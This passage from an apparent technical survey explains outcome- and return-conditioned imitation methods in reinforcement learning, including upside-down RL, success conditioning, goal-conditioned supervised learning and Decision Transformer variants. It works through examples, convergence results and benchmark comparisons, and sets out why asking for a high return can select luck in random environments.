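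The second guarantee is stronger but requires that each action in a given state has only one possible result. If the data-collecting policy tries every action in every state, the model that best fits the relabelled data reaches goals as well as any policy can. This works because each action it copies began a route that reached the goal on time, and after taking that action, the model can again choose one that begins such a route. If results are uncertain, the copied action may have worked by chance.

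### Upside-down reinforcement learning step by step

A designer can specify a goal such as a position on a table, but one who wants the highest possible return doesn't know in advance what number to request. In upside-down reinforcement learning, Srivastava and colleagues raised the requested return as the agent's own results improved. Their agents started with no log of past attempts and built one up as follows.

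1. The agent plays a few episodes with random actions.
2. The program keeps the episodes with the highest returns in a buffer of fixed size. Low-scoring episodes drop out as better ones arrive.
3. The network trains on the buffer. For a step drawn at random from an episode, its input is the state, the return-to-go and the number of steps left, and its target is the recorded action.
4. The program takes the best few episodes and computes the mean and standard deviation of their returns. It then requests a return drawn uniformly between the mean and one standard deviation above it, over their average length.
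5. The agent plays new episodes under such requests, and these go into the buffer for the next round of training.

If the best episodes average 200 points with a standard deviation of 20, the program asks the agent for between 200 and 220 points. It updates the request during the episode. For example, if the program asks for 210 points in 300 steps and the agent earns 5 points in the first step, the new request is for 205 points in 299 steps. For evaluation, the program asks for only the mean, on the assumption that the agent can repeat what it has recently achieved. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this assumption fails in very random worlds.

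When the request was appended to the state, results varied widely between runs, because a network can lower its loss early in training while barely using the request. Designs in which the request multiplies the network's internal signals were more reliable. Kumar and colleagues also got clearly better results from multiplication.

The benchmark compared the method with tuned versions of established methods, using 20 independent runs per task. DQN learns action values, while the other methods in the table improve a policy more directly.

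| Task | Training steps | Result of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 10 million | Solved, with over 200 points; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodge fireballs) | 10 million | Comfortably ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer (move a three-part robot through fluid) | 5 million | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum (balance a jointed pole on a cart) | 5 million | Much slower than the others; some runs failed |

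Srivastava and colleagues describe these tasks as solved problems, useful for comparison rather than for setting records. The pendulum result is still poor, because the established methods usually solved that task within the first million steps.

The method looks better when rewards come late. In a second set of experiments, the agent received all its reward at the last step of each episode. The established methods became unstable, slowed down or failed. On LunarLander, only A2C reached good performance, and only for a few of the settings tried. The upside-down agents kept much of their performance, and on the pendulum they improved. A method that bootstraps has to pass the final reward back through a long chain of estimates, whereas the upside-down label sums the rewards over the rest of the episode and so includes the final reward from the first step. Srivastava and colleagues did not claim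 that conventional methods cannot solve such tasks, and other conventional techniques might well solve them.

### Returns or advantages as labels

A return-to-go depends on the state as well as the action. A spacecraft hovering just above the pad, for example, will probably score well whatever it does next. Labelling actions with advantages instead largely removes this effect. Kumar and colleagues compared the two labels in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. To calculate each action's advantage, they trained a second network to predict the return from each state and subtracted its prediction from the return that followed.

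The version conditioned on advantages scored 238 ± 1.3 on LunarLander and did substantially better than the version conditioned on returns on every task tested. It beat TRPO and did about as well as PPO or better. Kumar and colleagues compared their 238 with a score of about 150 from the first report on upside-down reinforcement learning, but that comparison is out of date because the later version of that report gives a score of over 200 on the same task. Srivastava and colleagues caution that small implementation details can change such numbers a great deal.

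They also point out a mismatch in the return-conditioned version. In training, the label is the return-to-go, which usually shrinks as an episode proceeds, but when the agent acts, it keeps the same high target throughout. In a game that pays one point per step, the network trains on late states with low labels and then has to act in those states with a high one. The upside-down method avoids this by subtracting each reward from the target. Some of the gap between returns and advantages may therefore come from this choice and not from the labels themselves.

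To compute advantages, Kumar and colleagues trained the prediction network partly on its own estimates, which brings back some of the bootstrapping that outcome-conditioned imitation was meant to avoid. Each label also reflects luck in the single episode it came from, which only averaging over many attempts would remove.

### What repetition adds to the three-action example

In the three-action example, the actions earn the top score with probabilities 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8. After one round of training, an agent asked for the top score earns it 46% of the time. If the agent makes 1,000 new attempts under that request, it earns about 456 top scores. It takes the third action about 471 times, which produces about 376 of them. Given the same request, a model trained on these attempts takes the third action 83% of the time and succeeds in 69% of attempts.

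| Training rounds | First | Second | Third | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (behaviour policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 79% |

Each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and rescales. For a single decision, Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the success rate after $k$ rounds as

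$$V_k = \frac{\sum_a \beta(a)\,p_a^{\,k+1}}{\sum_a \beta(a)\,p_a^{\,k}},$$

where $\beta$ is the original behaviour policy and $p_a$ is the success probability of action $a$. As $k$ grows, the largest $p_a$ dominates both sums and the ratio approaches it, here 80%.

Repetition also helps when the best action is rare at first. In the version where the behaviour policy takes the third action only 1% of the time, one round brings success to 20%, and the next four bring it to 35%, 57%, 72% and 78%. If the policy never takes the third action, success can't rise above the second action's 20%, however many rounds follow. In practice this limit is stricter than the formula suggests, because a finite log can miss a rare action by chance. An action with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 37% of logs of 1,000 attempts, and a model that only counts frequencies will then never try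 it.

These figures apply when each round uses only new attempts. Pooling the first 1,000 attempts with the next 1,000 gives 63% after the second round instead of 69%, because the old attempts still contain many lucky successes with the first two actions.

Brun and Sun call this update success conditioning. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes its wide use, including in language models that train on their own correct reasoning, but leaves open whether repeating it always leads to the best policy. Brun and Sun prove that, in a broad class of decision problems with many steps, repeating the update converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy already tried. Repetition also helps when a strong opening move earned little credit because bad play followed it. As later play improves, the opening leads to success more often, so its probability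 rises.

The proof uses exact success probabilities, so it leaves out errors from small samples and imperfect networks. In the three-action example, the formula above shows that four rounds bring the success rate within one percentage point of the best, and Brun and Sun's bound guarantees this after five. Convergence can be slow in problems with many steps, where their bound on the number of rounds can grow very fast as the allowed error shrinks. Standard dynamic programming needs far fewer rounds when the rules of the world are known. Brun and Sun see some value in the slowness, because a policy that changes gradually is more stable and keeps trying a range of actions.

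Štrupl and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for reward-weighted regression in 2022. Its repeated updates converge to an optimal policy if all rewards are positive and the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

### How repetition can make a model worse

The guarantee for success conditioning depends on the agent being conditioned on the same outcome every time it collects data. Goal-conditioned supervised learning collects data under many different goals and pools the results. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that this pooling can make the model worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

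A small example with two goals, A and B, and two actions shows how. The first action reaches A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. The second reaches B 40% of the time and otherwise reaches neither goal. The agent starts with the best possible policy, which is to take the first action when asked for A and the second when asked for B. Half the requests are for A and half are for B.

In 1,000 attempts, the agent takes each action 500 times. The first action reaches B by accident 150 times, and the second reaches it 200 times. Hindsight relabelling counts all 350 as examples of how to reach B, so the retrained model takes the first action in 43% of its attempts at B. Its success rate at B falls from 40% to 36%. The first action is now even more common in the data, so success falls to 33% after the second round and 32% after the third, and eventually approaches 30%. The agent started with the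 better action for B, but repeated retraining gradually replaced it with the worse one.

Eysenbach and colleagues split each round into two steps to explain this. The model first averages the behaviour it showed for all goals, then reweights that average by how often each action led to the goal in question. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can reduce performance by more than the reweighting improves it. In their two-task example, the two steps together reduced performance by about 13%. The risk is greatest when different goals require different actions in the same states. If the agent visits separate states for separate goals, the averaging has no effect.

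One remedy is to collect data under requests for a single outcome. In the example, an agent that only ever gets requests for B never takes the first action and stays at 40%. With exact updates and every action tried at the start, this is the case that Brun and Sun's theorem covers. For a user who needs several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction that they call normalization. A second network learns the average behaviour without seeing any goal, and the agent multiplies its old policy for a goal by the ratio of the two networks' outputs:

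$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \beta(a \mid s, g)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s, g)$ is the policy that collected the data for goal $g$, $\pi$ is the newly trained model and $\pi_N$ is the average. In the two-goal example, $\beta$ gives the first action zero probability when the goal is B, so the corrected policy still chooses the second. The full guarantee also needs stricter relabelling, which counts an accidental success only if the agent would have been about as likely to behave that way when asked for the goal it reached. Eysenbach and colleagues found this unnecessary in practice.

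How much this matters on realistic tasks depends on the mix of data. In a simple navigation problem where one goal was requested nine times as often as another, the normalized method learned a near-optimal route to the rarer goal, but the standard method never did. On the tasks from Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, normalization gained a median of only 3%. The gain rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the distribution of actions and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the original benchmark was accidentally easy because its data were close to uniform. This seems a fair explanation of why Ghosh and colleagues saw steady improvement from a procedure that doesn't guarantee it in general.

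Upside-down reinforcement learning has the same difficulty in principle, since it also pools attempts made under different requests. Another 2022 paper by Štrupl and colleagues, *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, describes a very simple random world in which a basic version of the method fails to converge to the best policy. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio, 2025) gives the first explicit estimates of when such methods converge. These estimates depend on the world's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state. This fits the two-goal example, where the decline starts from accidental arrivals at B.

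### From simulated agents to robots

The 2025 analysis also covers Online Decision Transformer, which Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced in 2022. This method applies the cycle to Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from a requested return and the recent history. The model first trains on a fixed log, then plays new episodes under a high requested return. The program relabels each episode with the return it actually earned and adds it to the training data. Training also encourages some randomness in the model's actions so that it keeps finding new behaviour, which imitating a log alone would not promote.

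In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied advantage labels to real robots with a method called RECAP. It trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate value network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. RECAP then labels each recorded action positive if its estimated advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, and adds the label to the model's text input during training. When the robot is in use, the model receives the positive label.

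RECAP's training data combine human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections in which a person takes over the controls during an attempt. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. By Physical Intelligence's own measurements, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The human corrections supply good new actions as well as labels, so these results don't isolate what the advantage labels contribute.

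*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) uses outcome labels in robot models that predict future camera images as well as actions. It gathers attempts that start from similar situations and end differently, and adds a success or failure label to the task description. Successful attempts train both kinds of prediction, but failed ones train only image prediction, so the model learns what failure looks like without learning to imitate the actions that led to it. Outcome-conditioned imitation usually trains the model on those actions too, as examples of what to do when the label is failure.

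## Sequence models that take a requested return

*Decision Transformer* applies return-conditioned supervised learning to stretches of recent history instead of single states. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated a recorded episode as a sequence, like a sentence, and trained a language-model architecture to predict the actions in it. They say the method differs from upside-down reinforcement learning mainly in its architecture and in how much history the network receives. It has no value function and doesn't bootstrap.

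### Tokens, training and the test loop

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. Its attention layers give each token a weighted average of information from tokens in the sequence, with larger weights for those that match it better. Chen and colleagues used the GPT design, in which a causal mask limits the average to the token itself and those before it, so the network can learn to predict each token from earlier ones.

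Decision Transformer has three tokens for every time step:

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action. The return-to-go comes before the action in the sequence, so the network can use it to predict the action. Plain rewards would not work the same way, because they describe what has already happened, and the action has to depend on what the user wants next.

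Each kind of token has its own linear layer, which turns the token's value into a vector of a standard length. For video games, a convolutional network processes the image instead. The model also adds a learned vector for the time step to all three tokens of that step. It receives only the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. $K$ was 20 for the walking robots and 30 or 50 for the video games.

In training, the program draws random stretches of $K$ steps from the log, and the network's output at each state token is its prediction of the action taken there. For a choice among a few buttons, the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, as in the earlier derivation. For continuous actions such as motor forces, it is the squared error:

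$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the prediction from everything in the stretch up to $s_t$. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this didn't improve performance.

With squared error, an ideal model learns only the average of $P(a \mid s, R)$, not the full distribution. If half of the matching examples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the best prediction under this loss is to drive straight into the obstacle.

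To use the trained model, the program runs a loop:

1. The user supplies a target return, such as 3,600 points for a simulated one-legged robot, and the simulator supplies the first state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the robot carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target. If the first step earns 3 points, the next return token is 3,597.
4. The program adds the new target and state to the sequence, drops anything older than $K$ steps and asks for the next action.

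Upside-down reinforcement learning uses the same countdown. Chen and colleagues based the target return on expert performance for the robots, although half of the expert's score worked better for one of them. For the video games, they used either the best return in the data or five times that return.

In a small demonstration, the model generated its own target return. The task was to find the shortest route to a goal in a random network of 20 nodes, using a log of 1,000 ten-step random walks. Each step before the goal lowered the return by one point, so the return gave the route's length. The model predicted the probability of each return, and the program multiplied these probabilities by a factor that favoured short routes and was about 110 times as large for a three-step route as for a six-step one. Kumar and colleagues derived a similar tilt towards high returns, with a different formula.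 The model's routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them did not appear in the random walks.

Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine published at about the same time, predicts states and returns as well as actions, so it can simulate what would follow from an action. To act, it generates several possible continuations, keeps those with the highest predicted returns, extends them and repeats, then takes the first action of the best one. The user doesn't have to name a target return, because the search looks for the highest return it can find. However, searching takes more computation and can favour a plan whose return the model has overestimated. Chen and colleagues suspect that value-based methods fail on fixed datasets for a similar reason, since they optimize against a learned function and so exploit its errors. Decision Transformer does no such optimization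 when it acts.

### The results of 2021

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its main locomotion tasks use three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs. Each robot has three datasets. The medium dataset comes from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. Medium-replay contains the data collected while training an agent to that level, and medium-expert combines medium data with expert data. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches expert play.

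The main competitor was conservative Q-learning, a form of Q-learning for fixed datasets that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions missing from the data. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on D4RL, four Atari games and the Key-to-Door puzzle. For Atari, they used 1% of the 50 million transitions recorded while training a DQN agent, or 500,000 transitions. An Atari score of 100 matches that of a professional player.

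| Test | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% |
| Hopper medium-expert, all reward at the end | 107.3 | 9.0 |

Decision Transformer's lead over conservative Q-learning in the first row has not lasted. Three-quarters of it comes from the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker, where Chen and colleagues listed conservative Q-learning at 48.6 and 26.7, scores they took from its original paper. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) point out in *RvS* that the published scores come from an early version of the datasets, with faults that a later version fixed. When they reran conservative Q-learning on the later version, it scored 97.8 and 86.1 on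 the same two tasks. Its average over the nine datasets becomes 80.6, ahead of Decision Transformer's 74.7.

The Atari scores are mixed. Decision Transformer's three runs on Breakout varied widely, averaging 267.5 with a spread of 97.5. Conservative Q-learning scored far higher than Decision Transformer on Qbert, and neither method learned to play Seaquest to a useful standard.

The Key-to-Door task shows more clearly what the return label contributes. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The log contained only random behaviour, which succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 10,000 episodes would include about 310 successes. In each of these, the agent picks up the key and the return label marks the episode as a success from the first step, so the model learns to pick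 up the key when given that label. The long delay before the reward hampers Q-learning, as it did in the late-reward tests of upside-down reinforcement learning. Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time with only 1,000 episodes in the log.

For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in each Hopper episode to its final step. This hardly affected Decision Transformer, which scored 107.6 with the ordinary rewards, but conservative Q-learning's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

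### Comparison with filtered cloning

Filtered cloning also did well on Key-to-Door, with success rates of 95.1% from the larger log and 69.9% from the smaller one. It did so without a return label or a target, so Decision Transformer may simply find the good episodes and copy them.

Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. Cloning the best 10% gave an average score of 56.7 on eight D4RL datasets, which included a simulated reaching arm but no medium-expert data. They report an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for it average 54.9. With either figure, conditioning on the return brought no overall advantage over cloning the best 10%.

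On Atari the result was very different:

| Game | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data, no label | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The difference probably depends on how much data remains after filtering, relative to how much the network has to learn. A tenth of a million-step locomotion dataset is 100,000 examples, each with a state of fewer than twenty numbers. That is enough to learn one way of walking, and the poorer episodes add little. A tenth of the Atari log is 50,000 examples, from which the network must learn both to recognise a ball and a paddle in an image and to play the game. Poor episodes can help with recognition because they show the ball and the paddle just as well as good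 ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expected return-conditioning to beat filtering in this situation.

The comparison with the best 10% combines the effect of training on all the data with the effect of the label, but the table also shows them separately. On Breakout, training on all the data without a label raises the score from 28.5 to 138.9, and adding the label raises it to 267.5. The label therefore accounts for about half of the gap, though this estimate is rough because there were only three runs and their scores varied widely. On Qbert, the label didn't help.

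Chen and colleagues object that filtered cloning is not a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires trying out the resulting policies. This is fair, but Decision Transformer users have to choose a target return, and Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task when they tested a similar method.

### The same request with a much simpler network

*RvS* tests which parts of these methods are necessary. Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a feed-forward network that had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input was the current state joined to a label, with no history. The label was either the average reward per step over the rest of the episode or a goal, such as a location to reach.

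| Tasks | Small network, return label | Small network, goal label | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 12 datasets | 54.7 | not tested | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 25.6 | 53.5 | 19.8 | 41.4 |
| Kitchen, 3 datasets | 1.0 | 54.0 | not tested | 36.7 |

The locomotion averages are lower than those above because they include datasets of random behaviour, from which none of these methods learned much. On the random datasets, conservative Q-learning averaged 10.1 and the two return-conditioned models averaged just under 4. Conservative Q-learning averaged 63.0 over all twelve datasets.

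The choice of label mattered far more than the choice of network. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze by combining parts of different routes in the data. Giving the small network a location instead of a return more than doubled its score. In Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several chores, the goal label worked well but the return label was useless. But to use a goal label, the designer has to know what the reward is for. Decision Transformer's AntMaze score is less certain than the others because Emmons and colleagues ran it with default settings.

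Simple networks still needed careful tuning. Wide networks usually did better, which fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' argument about network size. Some tasks also needed dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. On Kitchen, settings with nearly the same error on held-out data achieved returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. A designer who can't run the policy therefore has no reliable way to choose between them.

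*RvS* also gives a reason to doubt that the target works as a smooth dial. On the Walker medium-expert dataset, a target of 100 gave a score of about 70, while a target of 110 gave about 105. Scores in between hardly occurred, because the data came from one medium policy and one expert. Chen and colleagues had found that actual returns followed the target closely on Walker, but they used the medium-replay data, which come from an agent at many stages of training. The dial seems to need examples along its whole range. (What happens above that range is a separate problem.)

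Another comparison helps assess whether repeated data collection is necessary. On the five tasks from Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, the small network trained once on random attempts and reached 62% of its goals on average, compared with 58% for the repeated cycle. The network's lead comes from a single task, opening a door, where it scored 95.8% and the repeated cycle scored 28%. The repeated cycle did better on the other four.

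History can still help on some tasks. Earlier states add little for a walking robot, because its current state includes its joint angles and speeds. But history mattered greatly on Atari, which Emmons and colleagues did not test. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to one step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, even though each state already contained several frames of video. They guess that the log mixes many policies and that the history helps the network identify which one it is imitating.

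### Newer comparisons on the same benchmarks

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and behaviour cloning, using five runs per task. It tested the methods on the nine locomotion datasets twice, once with the ordinary rewards and once with all the reward at the end of the episode. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the test with end-of-episode reward and added filtered cloning with a small feed-forward network.

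| Method | Ordinary rewards | All reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 83.6 | 40.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 77.5 | 76.6 (75.4 in the 2025 runs) |
| Filtered cloning, best 10% | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Decision Transformer on the best 10% only | not tested | 72.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 38.7 | 38.7 |

Omori and colleagues tested filtered cloning only with the reward at the end of each episode, but its score belongs in both columns because the method uses rewards only to rank episodes by their total. Moving the reward doesn't change that total.

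With ordinary rewards, conservative Q-learning was the best of these methods. With late rewards its average halved, while Decision Transformer's barely changed. This confirms the direction of Chen and colleagues' 2021 result but not its size. On the three Hopper datasets with late rewards, they had reported scores of 5.2, 2.0 and 9.0 for conservative Q-learning, compared with 73.9, 83.1 and 42.4 in the newer runs. The test is also somewhat unfair to conservative Q-learning. The final reward depends on the whole episode, but the last state doesn't record what happened earlier, so a value function that receives only the state can't predict the reward accurately. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that moving the rewards may break the assumption behind such methods.

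Decision Transformer had a larger advantage on Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks. The data came from a learning agent at several stages of training, and the robot had to lift a cube or put a can in the right container. When the only reward was for success, Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts, behaviour cloning in 57% and conservative Q-learning in 30%.

Bhargava and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Conservative Q-learning reached its best locomotion score with about the top 5% of episodes, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse episodes sometimes harmed conservative Q-learning but never Decision Transformer, probably because the return label lets the model distinguish good episodes from bad ones. On Atari, using five times as much data multiplied Decision Transformer's average score by 2.5.

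They concluded that Decision Transformer is the best choice when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. The 2025 comparison undermines this by adding filtered cloning, which they had left out. Filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine locomotion datasets and on both robot-arm tasks, where the average success rates were 89% and 86%. It had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

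These leads are small. The locomotion averages of 78.2 and 75.4 each have a spread of about 6 points, and nearly all of the difference comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where the scores were 93.5 and 71.6. Even a tie counts against the more complicated method. Omori and colleagues explain the similar results by the equivalence in the three-action example. If the return label just marks each episode as good or bad, and the current state contains everything relevant, asking for a good episode amounts to cloning the good ones.

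Decision Transformer did slightly worse on the locomotion tasks when it trained on only the best 10% of episodes, so it apparently learns something useful from the rest. Even with all the episodes, it did not outperform the small network. For the robot arms, both papers also set Decision Transformer's context to a single step, which removes the history that had helped so much on Atari.

Omori and colleagues also ask whether Decision Transformer is ever preferable for robot tasks with numerical states. The standard version does not seem to be preferable on the locomotion tasks, where conservative Q-learning does better with ordinary rewards and filtered cloning does at least as well with late rewards. The robot-arm results are less clear. Bhargava and colleagues found that when the robot also got rewards along the way, Decision Transformer succeeded in 90% of attempts and conservative Q-learning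 in 35%. Filtered cloning might match that, as it did with a reward only for success, but Omori and colleagues did not test it. Decision Transformer still has its clearest advantage when images make learning hard and good episodes are few, a setting the 2025 experiments did not include.

### Changing where the return enters the network

Two papers from one group at Peking University suggest that part of the problem lies in how the original design uses the return. In the first, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return token should matter. Each return-to-go differs from the next by one reward:

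$$\hat R_i - \hat R_{i+1} = r_i.$$

The older return tokens therefore add only information about which rewards the agent has already received. In the standard theory of partially observed environments, the history of observations and actions contains everything needed to estimate the current state, so past rewards add nothing to that estimate.

Their Decoupled Decision Transformer removes the returns from the sequence, leaving two tokens per step. The latest return then adjusts the transformer's output just before the network predicts an action:

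$$x' = \gamma(\hat R_t)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(\hat R_t).$$

Here $x$ is the output vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries. The functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and give each entry its own scale and shift. This technique, called adaptive layer normalization, comes from image generation. To test their argument directly, Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary Decision Transformer with the older return tokens masked out.

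| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Older returns masked | Decoupled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Average of all nine | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

The decoupled version improved on every dataset. But masking the older returns (middle column) removes the same redundant information and gains almost nothing, which counts against the explanation. The improvement more likely comes from letting the return act directly on the output, where its effect can't easily be lost. Srivastava and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that multiplying a network's internal signals by the request worked better than adding the request to the input. On the number puzzle 2048, where chance plays a large part, all three versions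 scored 0.93.

The new version's average of 82.6 is higher than filtered cloning's 78.2, although the scores come from different papers. Almost all of that lead comes from Hopper medium, where the new version scored 99.4, compared with 61.1 for filtered cloning in the 2025 tests. Copying the best tenth of the data would not easily explain a score that high, so it would be a real advantage if other groups can reproduce it. The new version is about level with conservative Q-learning on ordinary rewards. Wang and colleagues report a much larger lead because their table still has the low scores from the early datasets.

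The second paper, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presents SlimDT, a family of designs that also keep the return out of the sequence. Its locomotion scores match those of the decoupled version to the decimal, so it does not provide independent confirmation. The shorter sequence does save computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the sequence length, and shortening the sequence by a third reduces that computation to about four-ninths of the original amount.

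SlimDT's new evidence comes from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, hammers a nail or opens a door. SlimDT's reported average is 53.1, against 32.2 for Decision Transformer, but the 53.1 is based on the best of several variants for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3, still a large improvement.

Adaptive layer normalization, the technique behind the locomotion gains, did not work on Adroit. The best variant there combined the states with the returns from the whole window of recent steps. According to Wang and colleagues, rewards on these tasks jump suddenly after tiny changes in the state, so past rewards can reveal events that the network would otherwise miss. This limits the first paper's claim that old returns are redundant, since returns that add nothing in theory may still help a network that doesn't extract enough information from the state.

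Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) go further in *DT-JEPA* and drop the return altogether. They argue that a single number describes the future poorly, because very different trajectories can have the same return. Their model first learns from data without rewards to predict a summary of what will happen next, then uses this prediction in place of the return. The prediction describes a likely future, not necessarily a desirable one, so the method also needs information about what the user wants. For each new task, Ni and colleagues fine-tune the model with a learned value function and some fresh interaction with the environment.

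## Why asking for a high score can select luck

The walking robots and Atari games in the previous section respond in nearly the same way whenever an agent repeats an action in the same state, so a sequence of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) argues that these benchmarks hide a weakness of return-conditioned models. Conversations, driving and unfamiliar places involve events that the agent can't control, so a high return there may be due to luck.

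Asking for a high return can select luck because the ideal model chooses each action in proportion to how often it preceded the requested return in the log. The return label is the same whether the action usually leads to that return, agents took it very often and sometimes got lucky, or no other action can produce that exact return.

### A safe payment and a gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with a single decision between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the safe action gives 0.9 and the gamble averages 0.1. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so its average reward is 0.5.

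The highest return in the log is 1, so that is a natural target. Only the gamble ever pays 1, and the ideal model therefore gives the safe action a probability of

$$0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.$$

It gambles every time and averages 0.1, far below the behaviour policy's average. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that, in a single decision, asking for success can't make the ideal model do worse than its data. That result applies only when the score has two possible values, and here it can be 0, 0.9 or 1.

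Repeating the cycle of acting and retraining doesn't help either. Under a request for 1, all the new attempts are gambles, so the safe action disappears from the data. Asking for 0.9 does work, because it selects the safe action every time. But the user has to find out that 0.9 is the right target, and using the highest return in the log would give a different one.

### When no target helps

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, changing the target is no use. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The better action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. The worse action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and accounts for the other 90%. A typical log of 1,000 attempts looks like this:

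| Action | Times taken | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Worse | 900 | 90 | 810 |

The worse action is taken nine times as often as the better one but is a ninth as likely to succeed, so the two produce equal numbers of successes. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. This is better than the behaviour policy's 0.18 but worse than the 0.9 from always taking the better action. If asked for 0, the only other return in the data, the model chooses the better action about 1% of the time.

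A larger log would have the same proportions. Filtered cloning has the same problem, since it would copy the 180 successes, half of which are lucky. If the designer can collect new attempts, repeating the process helps in this case, raising the average to 0.82 after a second round and 0.89 after a third. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow new attempts.

### A bound on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how far the ideal model can fall short of a request in problems with many steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and an episode has $H$ steps, so no return is higher than $H$. The target in state $s$ is $f(s)$. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

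1. Return coverage: from every starting state $s_1$, the behaviour policy obtains the target return $f(s_1)$ with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. Near-determinism: every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\varepsilon$.
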